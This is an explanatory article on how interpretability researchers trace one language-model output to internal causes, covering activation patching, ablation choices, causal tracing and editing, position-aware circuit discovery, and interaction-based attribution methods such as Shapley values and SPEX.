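# Tracing one output to its internal causes in billion-parameter language models, and why it is hard

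## What it means to explain one output from inside a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece. Explaining one of its outputs from inside the model means finding the internal calculations that produced it. That means identifying which parts of the model contributed, at which words, and in what order. This task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their inner workings.

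Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, including the parameters, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, developers start with random parameter values and have the model predict the next word trillions of times. After each attempt, an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained parameters carry out, so researchers have a complete record of the calculation but still cannot explain it.

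Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested a model on unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" rather than "do". The verb has to agree with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer. If "athlete" were changed to "athletes", the right answer would be "do". If the model gives "does" the higher score, explaining that output means identifying what inside the model caused it.

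Their test used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download it, and researchers still use it as a standard test model.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the vocabulary holds 128,000 tokens, and an English token averages 3.94 characters. The six words of the example can count as six tokens. For each token's position in the text, the model keeps a separate list of 4,096 numbers. At the start, each list reflects only the token at that position. The model then updates the lists in 32 successive processing steps, called layers.

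They change them by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. At every position and every layer,

*state after the layer = state before it + what the attention heads add + what the MLP neurons add.*

The final state is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers added. The model also rescales the stream before each part reads it. For a fixed input, this mostly amounts to reweighting the contributions, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The sum makes it easy to split the final score into contributions from named parts, but it doesn't show what caused what, because the amount that layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 added before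 it.

Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32. A head computes three short lists from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions. Writing A(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j, and v(j) for the value there,

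*mixture at position i = A(i, 1)·v(1) + A(i, 2)·v(2) + … + A(i, i)·v(i),*

and the head adds this mixture, after one more multiplication, to the stream at position i. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with "We were sitting on the river bank". At "bank" a head may give "river" a high weight and "were" a low one, so that the state at "bank" takes in a good deal of "river", enough to separate the geographical sense from the financial one. A word can thus matter to a head in two ways, by supplying the content that the head copies or by changing where the head copies from.

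Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an older kind of neural network, with 14,336 neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at one position. It then multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result back to the stream at the same position, so it copies nothing between positions. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron directly relevant to the example. A positive activation raises the scores of "are" and "were" and lowers those of singular verbs, while a negative activation has the opposite effect.

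After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position, here the one above "like", into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier positions affect these scores only by shaping this final state, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

### How earlier words reach the last position

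So the information that the subject is singular, which enters at position 2, has to affect the state at position 6. Attention in these models runs only from left to right. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the state at a position therefore depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The state at "athlete" can reflect only "The athlete", while the state at "like" can reflect the whole prompt.

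It could do so by many routes. A head in a middle layer could copy information straight from "athlete" to "like". Or an early head could copy it to "that", and a later one from "that" to "like", since each layer mixes states that previous layers have already mixed. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number through Pythia-70M, a research model with only 70 million parameters, and found both direct routes and routes through an intermediate position. The 2024 study of agreement circuits also found that the word "that" and the verb after it pick up information from the subject in the middle layers.

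Solinsky and Pakhomov also intervened on the model. When they removed the activation patterns that represented "plural" at a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs, and adding such patterns had the opposite effect. The corresponding "singular" patterns had much less effect. They interpret this to mean that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark, and they report similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. In the athlete sentence, part of the reason for "does" may therefore be the absence of a plural mark at position 2, which a search for active parts would miss.

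By the last position, then, the state combines information from much of the prompt, and in a mathematical sense from all of it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for standard transformers with randomly chosen starting parameters, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states, and that ordinary training preserves this. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final state. In principle, one could work out every word before "like" from the list of numbers above it.

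### The question, and some easier ones near it

Explaining one output from inside a model means identifying the units, positions, layers and generation steps that caused it. A unit is whatever one chooses as the smallest part of the explanation, such as an attention head or a neuron. A generation step is one run of the model, which produces one token. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new method for this task, describes the aim as learning which internal computations caused an output and what role each component plays, and calls this an open problem.

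Researchers say an activation "caused" an output if changing the activation and then running the rest of the calculation changes the output. In the example, they measure this change with the logit difference, which is the score for "does" minus the score for "do".

Input attribution methods answer the easier question of which words in the prompt mattered, often by measuring how sensitive the output is to each word. A sensible method would correctly put "athlete" near the top, but it would not show the route from position 2 to position 6. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a flaw in an explanation of the model.

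Another easier question is what information the activations contain. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the activations at a given layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. But the uniqueness proof implies that the final state contains information about every word, whether or not that word affected the verb, though it doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could extract it. When Solinsky and Pakhomov altered the features associated with plural nouns in Pythia-70M, only some of them affected the verb. A probe could also find the other features, which don't help explain the verb.

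Much of the research on circuits, the small sets of parts that produce a given behaviour, explains something broader than one output. In the usual workflow, as described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers assemble a dataset for a task such as addition, score the model's parts on every example, and average the scores to get one circuit. They don't check whether the model handles all the examples the same way, and it may not. Quanta Magazine reports that a model sometimes switches to another method when the task changes only slightly, for no reason researchers can see. A circuit for subject–verb agreement in general could therefore be accurate on average but wrong about the example of the athlete and the managers.

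### Two forms of entanglement

An output depends on many pieces of data at once. The difficulty this causes can be called "data-point entanglement", though this is not a standard term. It is unrelated to "entangled tokens", which some researchers use to mean tokens whose scores rise together. Data-point entanglement covers two situations.

One difficulty is that the effects of the prompt's tokens depend on one another. In the example, "The athlete that the managers like", the word "athlete" calls for a singular verb. Replacing "that" with "and" gives "The athlete and the managers like", where "athlete" is half of a plural subject. Because its effect depends on the other words, "athlete" has no fixed share of the credit for "does". The state at the last position also blends information from the words without marking which part came from which.

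The effects of individual training examples are also entangled. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and every batch of text adjusted the same shared parameters. The model presumably learned to follow a singular subject with a singular verb partly from an enormous number of sentences, hardly any of which was indispensable. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on attributing behaviour to training data, frames the problem as predicting how an output would change if the training data changed. It notes that checking such a prediction means training the model again, which can be very expensive for a large model. A researcher can change a word of the prompt and see the result in a moment, so tracing a token to the prompt and tracing the same token to the training data call for different methods.

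### Three sources of difficulty

Even in a tiny model, causes that act together are hard to identify by switching parts off one at a time. Models sometimes contain several independent clusters of components that do the same thing. In other cases, when researchers deactivate one part, others change their behaviour and take over its function. Either way, removing a part that contributes to the output can leave the output almost unchanged. The thorough remedy is to test every combination of parts, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues say takes 2^n runs of the model for n components. Treating each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers as a single component is far too coarse to explain much, but would still require about 4.3 billion runs for one output.

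At a useful level of detail, n is far larger than 32. Meta's published configuration lists 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, which gives 458,752 neuron activations at every position. Like Arora, Wu and colleagues, we have to count a neuron separately at each position, because its activations at "athlete" and "managers" are different events with different consequences. The six-word prompt therefore has about 2.75 million candidates, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, has about 459 million. Attention heads add 1,024 per position. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, has 6.7 million neurons per position. These totals also assume that neurons are the right thing to count, which is doubtful if the superposition hypothesis is correct and a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

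An explanation may involve far fewer components than must be searched to find it. On agreement sentences like the example, Arora, Wu and colleagues held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, and the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. That result describes whole sets of similar sentences. For a single question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons with high scores, from which they selected 23 by hand as especially meaningful. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

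Causes are also spread across positions and over time, and they are not always where the relevant information is. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports experiments that cut individual attention links between positions in Qwen3-8B. The experiments found that ordinary context words, by attending to a name earlier in the text, affected how well later positions could copy that name. Most of those context words held no information about the name, so a search limited to positions where the name is readable would miss them.

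A model rarely stops after one token. It appends "does" to the prompt as position 7 and runs again, so its own output becomes one of the causes of later tokens. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the 300th may depend on a calculation made while producing the 20th. Most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. To learn why a model reached a wrong conclusion at the end of a long answer, a researcher must first work out which token to investigate.

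## Posing the question and testing each layer and position

The question "Why did the model say 'does'?" is too vague to answer by measurement. It could mean why the model produced a verb at all, why it chose a form of "do" rather than "is" or "has", or why it chose the singular, and these have different answers inside the model. Researchers make the question specific by choosing the output token they want to explain and an alternative to compare it with. For "The athlete that the managers like", comparing "does" with "do" narrows the question to why the model chose the singular.

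Researchers then measure the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "does" minus its score for "do". The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so a difference of 2 makes "does" about 7.4 times as likely as "do", whatever the other tokens score. Any part of the model that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference. This is useful because such a part helps explain why a verb comes next but not why the verb is singular.

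In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend computing several measures but trust the logit difference most. Each part of a transformer adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference changes roughly in proportion to that addition, while probability does not. A part that adds 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

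Measuring probability can also miss parts of the model that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Two of the model's attention heads make "Mary" less likely. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of answering "Mary" fell to about 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They found only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

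The difference between the scores for "does" and "do" rises whether "does" gains or "do" loses, so an intervention that simply damages the model can look like a step towards the right answer. Looking at the two scores separately guards against this. When an output has no obvious alternative to compare it with, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities has moved, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the question.

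### The counterfactual prompt

Arora and colleagues pair the athlete sentence with "The athletes that the managers like", where the correct next verb is "do". This is a counterfactual prompt, meaning that it differs from the original in one respect that changes the answer. Both prompts have six tokens and differ only at position 2, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Comparing the two runs can only reveal parts of the model that deal with the difference between them. Parts that detect that the text is English, or that a verb should follow, behave the same way in both runs, so the comparison doesn't reveal them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian version locates the parts that represent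 the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve.

To learn how strongly the nearer noun pushes the model towards "do" in the athlete example, one would likewise change "managers" to "manager" and leave "athlete" alone. The correct verb would still be "does", but the logit difference would probably shift.

The choice of which words to change can determine what a search finds. In the John and Mary sentences, three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause instead. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small, specific changes while exploring, and a wide range of changes when confirming a finished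 explanation.

### Patching one layer and position at a time

Patching means replacing an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. The following example applies patching to the athlete sentence, with made-up scores.

1. Run the original prompt, "The athlete that the managers like", and record the logit difference, say +3.
2. Run the changed prompt, "The athletes that the managers like". Record the logit difference, say −2, and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
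3. Run the original prompt again. When the calculation reaches a chosen layer and position, such as layer 12 at "athlete", overwrite the 4,096 numbers there with the stored ones. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, say +1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position, changing one at a time.

It helps to express each result as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

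*patching effect = (original − patched) / (original − changed).*

In the example, this gives (3 − 1) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.4, so the patch moved the model two fifths of the way from "does" to "do". An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully reproduced the changed prompt's result.

With 32 layers and six positions, the procedure takes 192 patched runs, each filling one cell of a grid. Some of the values follow from the design of the model. The effect at position 1 is zero in every layer, because "The" comes before the changed word, so its state is identical in both runs. Overwriting position 2 before the first layer is the same as changing the word, so the effect is 1. After the last layer, only position 6 feeds the output, so overwriting the state there also gives 1.

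The cells in between show how the information travelled. Suppose the effect at "athlete" stays near 1 up to layer 14 and then drops sharply, while the effect at "like" rises. Heads around layer 14 have probably copied the subject's number directly from "athlete" to "like", so patching "athlete" in later layers has little effect. If the effect rose first at "that" and then at "like", the information probably went through "that".

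Patching the residual stream at one layer also copies what all the earlier layers added, so a high value doesn't show that the layer itself computed anything relevant. To find which components produced the effect, researchers patch only the output of a single MLP or attention head. They can then use path patching, which passes the changed value to just one later component and leaves all the others with the original. This separates a direct influence on that component from one that passes through other components in between.

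*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, makes a full layer-by-position map for each example. A small subset of positions accounts for most of the effect. These maps take a lot of compute. A 1,000-token prompt would take 32,000 patched runs in Llama 3.1 8B, one for each layer and position. Testing individual neurons would take even more, so researchers use faster approximations.

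### Which run receives the patch

The steps above put values from the changed prompt into the original run to find activations that the model needs in order to prefer "does". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising does the reverse, putting values from the original prompt into a run on "The athletes that the managers like" to find activations that are enough to restore the preference for "does".

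Noising and denoising can identify different activations. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The changed prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any of them disrupts the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output has no effect on its own because "Peace" is still missing.

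Redundancy has the opposite effect. If two heads both carry the subject's number to "like" and either is enough, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring either brings "does" back. In real models, backup heads seem to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so breaking the original head still showed about 30% of its real effect. Patching one part at a time, whether to break it or restore it, can miss causes that act jointly.

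The direction of patching may also matter for the athlete prompt. If models mark only plurals, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest, noising inserts a plural mark at position 2 and denoising removes one, so the two maps may not match. Making both takes little compute on a six-token prompt.

### What to put in an activation's place

If there is no suitable second prompt, or a researcher wants to switch off part of the model, they can use ablation. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.

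Zero has no special meaning inside a model, so zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero, doesn't necessarily turn it off. If an activation stays around 5 on ordinary text, the later layers have adapted to 5, and a sudden zero gives them an input they may never have received in training. Zero ablation is reasonable for a neuron that is usually at or near zero, but risky otherwise.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset, which removes only what varies across that dataset. So if the dataset contains only sentences that test subject-verb agreement, the average retains whatever those sentences have in common. The average may also be a pattern that no sentence produces, for example when a group of neurons shows one pattern for singular subjects and another for plural ones.

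A value from a counterfactual prompt is the safest of the three because the model computed it on an ordinary sentence. The patched run is still a hybrid, with a plural state at one point and singular states around it, and that exact combination never occurs in normal use.

Another option is to add random noise to the lists that represent the key words at the start. This needs no second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that it does more than remove information. On ordinary John and Mary sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With a name swapped, these heads worked as before, but with the two names' roles reversed. With noise added instead, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring one group of earlier heads then recovered all of the logit difference in the swapped sentences, but only about half of it in the noisy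 ones. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they recommend swapping words wherever a good substitute exists.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Patching yields a list of parts that seem to matter. To find out whether the list is enough, researchers ablate everything that isn't on it, all at once. Arora and colleagues use two scores for this. Write *m* for the logit difference, measured under four conditions: *m(model)* with nothing ablated, *m(circuit)* with everything outside the circuit ablated, *m(rest)* with the circuit itself ablated, and *m(none)* with everything ablated. Then

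*faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none)),*

*completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none)).*

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5. With only the circuit working, the difference is 3.65, so faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. With only the circuit removed, it is 1.2, so completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. The rest of the model still produces a fifth of the preference for "does", so the circuit is missing something, perhaps a backup mechanism.

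For a set of prompts, Arora and colleagues average the numerators and denominators separately, then divide. They picked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of prompts for each kind of agreement sentence and tested them on 40 new pairs. The roughly 200 neurons that preserved the model's preference for the right verb also had a nearly perfect completeness score.

The number of parts in a circuit also matters when judging such results. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the parts than 90% with 10%. Parts that work against the right answer can also make a score misleading. Suppose a model's helpful parts add 6 to the logit difference and its harmful parts subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones would also reach 3, so its faithfulness would be perfect. A high score can mislead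 in other ways too, so neither number is proof that an explanation is right.

### Causal tracing and the editing problem

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, an influential early use of layer-by-position maps, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a counterfactual prompt. For each of 1,000 facts, they ran the model normally and saved its internal states. They then ran it with noise added to the subject's tokens, such as those of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring the saved state at a different layer and position each time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

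The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. States in the last layers just before the answer also mattered, which was expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding. Most of that earlier effect came from MLPs, which recovered up to 6.6 points when restored, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They used this idea to build an editing method called ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the parameters of one middle MLP layer, and it worked well.

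The sharpness of Meng and colleagues' map depended partly on their choice of methods, so a map made with one set of choices is weak evidence for a precise location. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The measure mattered too. With swapped subjects, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the original finding as an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

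In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind ROME that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and tried editing each fact at a range of layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability.

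Hase and colleagues then tried erasing facts and strengthening them, among other variants, and tracing was hardly more useful. They suggest this is because information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, not where changing the parameters would be most effective. They do credit tracing with identifying the right token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

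This only slightly weakens patching as a way to explain an output, but it means that researchers can't confirm the explanation by editing the model. If a researcher edits layer 12 and "does" turns into "do", the change doesn't show that layer 12 originally produced "does".

Later work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues on this point. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Confining the edits to parts picked out by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the MLP layers that look facts up held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions or tried to train the old facts back in. They had identified these layers partly by examining intermediate states rather than only the effect on the output. Locating a fact can therefore help with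 editing it, but measuring effects on the answer is not enough.

It is also unclear whether the early MLP site exists in all models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. They found the site in the GPT and Llama families, but early attention layers mattered more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, while cutting them out of the restored run had little. A stronger test that zeroed their output supported the conclusion that attention mattered more. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the MLP site in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with early attention playing only a secondary role in Qwen. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those that tracing identified, so Park and Jo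 chose where to edit by testing different layers.

The traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". This makes it hard to say where a model stores the fact, but it is less of a problem for explaining a single output, which is about what happened on one particular prompt. Editing research still uses causal tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to choose a block of seven layers to edit in each of six models.

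### Keeping track of positions across prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, so they must decide which positions to compare. Another sentence in the benchmark that Arora and colleagues used, "The secretaries near the cars", has "cars" at position 5, where the athlete sentence has "managers", and has no position 6. Automatic methods commonly avoid the problem by adding up each component's scores over all positions, which means an attention head is either included in the circuit at every position or left out entirely.

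Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two errors caused by adding up a connection's scores across positions. Suppose the connection between two parts scores +5 at "athlete" and −5 at "managers". Its total is zero, even though it matters a great deal. The second error is that a connection that scores 1 at each of six positions has a total of 6 and outranks one that scores 5 at a single decisive word. To measure the first error, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different samples of the data. Overrating connections with small effects at many positions caused a difference of similar size.

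Position-aware edge attribution patching scores every connection separately at each position, including the connections that attention makes between positions. When an attention head at "like" attends to "athlete", the method separately scores the influence of the query at "like", the key at "athlete" and the value at "athlete". It estimates these scores with a fast approximation to patching.

To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled stretches, following a plan they call a schema. For the agreement sentences, a schema might have an opening word, a subject ("athlete" or "secretaries") and a modifier ("that the managers like" or "near the cars"). Researchers can then add up the scores within each stretch and average the totals over prompts. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. The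 results improved when they told it which words most influenced the model under study. One of their tasks uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. With that information, Claude separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human-designed schema did. Without it, Claude put all four digits in one stretch.

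On the year task, the position-aware circuits were as faithful as the older kind with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They were also smaller at a given level of faithfulness on the John and Mary sentences, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B.

The stretches have to come in the same order in every prompt, and there is no agreed way to tell a good schema from a bad one. If one label covers all of "that the managers like", opposite effects at "that" and "managers" can still cancel out. A researcher explaining only the athlete sentence can avoid these problems by keeping its six positions separate. They need a schema only to check whether the explanation carries over to other sentences.

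## Dividing credit when many inputs contribute

Removing one cause at a time works well when each adds its own share to the output, but it can overstate or understate a cause's contribution when causes act together. This can happen even in a prompt with only two relevant passages.

Suppose the passages are about a bridge, and a question follows them. The model scores the right answer 10 points above a wrong one when it has the information it needs. Without that information, the difference is 0.

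The question might be when the bridge opened, and both passages might give the year. Removing either passage alone leaves the score at 10, so each seems to contribute nothing, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The question might instead be where the bridge's designer was born. One passage names the designer and the other gives that person's birthplace, so the model needs both. Removing either passage causes a 10-point drop, so the separate effects add up to 20 points, although there were only 10 to explain.

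Researchers can also start with both passages missing and restore one at a time, which reverses both results. Either passage alone restores all 10 points for the opening year, but neither alone restores any for the birthplace. For the same reason, noising and denoising give different results when researchers patch activations inside a model.

### Shapley values

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method in game theory for dividing credit. Applying it here means adding the passages to the prompt in every possible order and measuring how much the score rises when each is added. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise from adding it, taken over all the orders.

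For the opening year, the first passage adds 10 and the second adds 0. Each passage comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. For the birthplace, the first passage adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each again gets 5.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which gets rid of the double counting. But they are the same for both questions, and they would also be the same if each passage independently supplied half of the evidence. Someone who deleted one passage would lose 0, 10 or 5 points in the three cases, and "5 and 5" doesn't tell them which to expect. To tell the cases apart, researchers need another number, the interaction:

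*interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither.*

| | Either passage is enough | The model needs both | Each adds 5 independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing one | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of removing both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from restoring one | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Interaction | −10 | +10 | 0 |

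A negative interaction means that the passages are redundant, and a positive one means that they depend on each other.

Interactions can involve more than two items, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets of all sizes. Exact Shapley values depend on every subset, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample of subsets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that measure every interaction up to a given size stop being practical at around 20 items.

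### Finding the few combinations that matter

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 items. It masks many parts of the prompt at once, records the model's score, repeats this with different masks, and works out which interactions would produce those scores.

It does this by writing the score as a formula. Let *a* be +1 when the first bridge passage is present and −1 when it is masked, and let *b* do the same for the second. Then the two questions give

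*opening year: score = 7.5 + 2.5a + 2.5b − 2.5ab,*

*birthplace: score = 2.5 + 2.5a + 2.5b + 2.5ab.*

The formulas have identical terms for the individual passages and differ only in the constant and the sign of the joint term *ab*. With 100 items, such a formula could have 2^100 terms, too many to measure. SPEX assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero and that the large ones involve only a few items each, usually fewer than five.

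SPEX chooses its masks so that the terms fall into 256 groups and the model's scores give only the sum of each group. Because large terms are rare, many groups contain just one large term. To identify the items in that term, SPEX runs the same masks again with some items flipped, masking them where they were present and including them where they were masked. Flipping the first passage, *a*, changes the sign of only the terms that contain it. After several rounds with different items flipped, the pattern of sign changes identifies the items in the large term.

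Flipping items one by one would take 100 rounds. SPEX instead flips sets of items chosen using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message when some of its symbols arrive wrong. This takes 40 rounds for 100 items, and the small terms in a group rarely make the result wrong. SPEX then subtracts the term it has found, which may leave another large term alone in its group, and searches again. It uses three different groupings, each with 41 rounds of 256 runs, including one round with nothing flipped. The total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs, which is far fewer than 2^100 but still a lot for explaining one output. With fewer groups, SPEX needs fewer runs but can miss interactions it would otherwise find.

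Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's scores on 10,000 new random maskings. They call this measure faithfulness, but it differs from the one used for circuits. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On film reviews of more than 1,000 words, with a small model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, SPEX scored 0.71, and the best method that gives each word a fixed share scored 0.59. When Llama 3.2 3B answered questions about texts of 512 to 1,023 words, the results were 0.55 and 0.48. Interactions clearly help, but almost half of the variation in that second test remained unexplained. On the long reviews, estimated Shapley values scored −17.31, far worse than guessing the average. They are designed to add up to the score for the full prompt, so their poor predictions for other maskings aren't surprising.

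Because SPEX needs only a model's outputs, it also works on models whose internals are secret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. With Shapley values, most of the blame went to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever".

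*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations by changing the words. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This suggests that the model was recognising the famous version of the puzzle from a combination of words. The test provides better evidence than a good score on masked prompts because the reworded problem is ordinary English.

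### Fewer runs, with one more assumption

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three sentences matter as a group, some of the pairs and single sentences within it should matter too. They checked this on a text classifier and a model that matches images to captions. When they dropped one item from a group with a large effect, the remaining group's effect was also among the largest more than 80% of the time on average.

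ProxySPEX masks items at random, runs the model, and fits a set of decision trees that predict the model's score from the masks. A tree might first split on whether sentence 3 is present and then, if it is, on whether sentence 8 is present. Two splits on the same branch can represent an interaction. The method then converts the trees into the kind of formula that SPEX uses and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in the paper's tests.

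A tree starts with a question whose answer improves the prediction by itself, which is why the hierarchy matters. Both bridge formulas contain *a* and *b* as well as *ab*, so asking about either passage first improves the prediction. If the score were 10 when exactly one passage was present and 0 otherwise, the formula would be 5 − 5*ab*, and asking about either passage alone would not help. Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees do poorly on artificial examples made up only of five-item interactions. Language models may rarely behave like that, but the method can't rule it out for a particular prompt.

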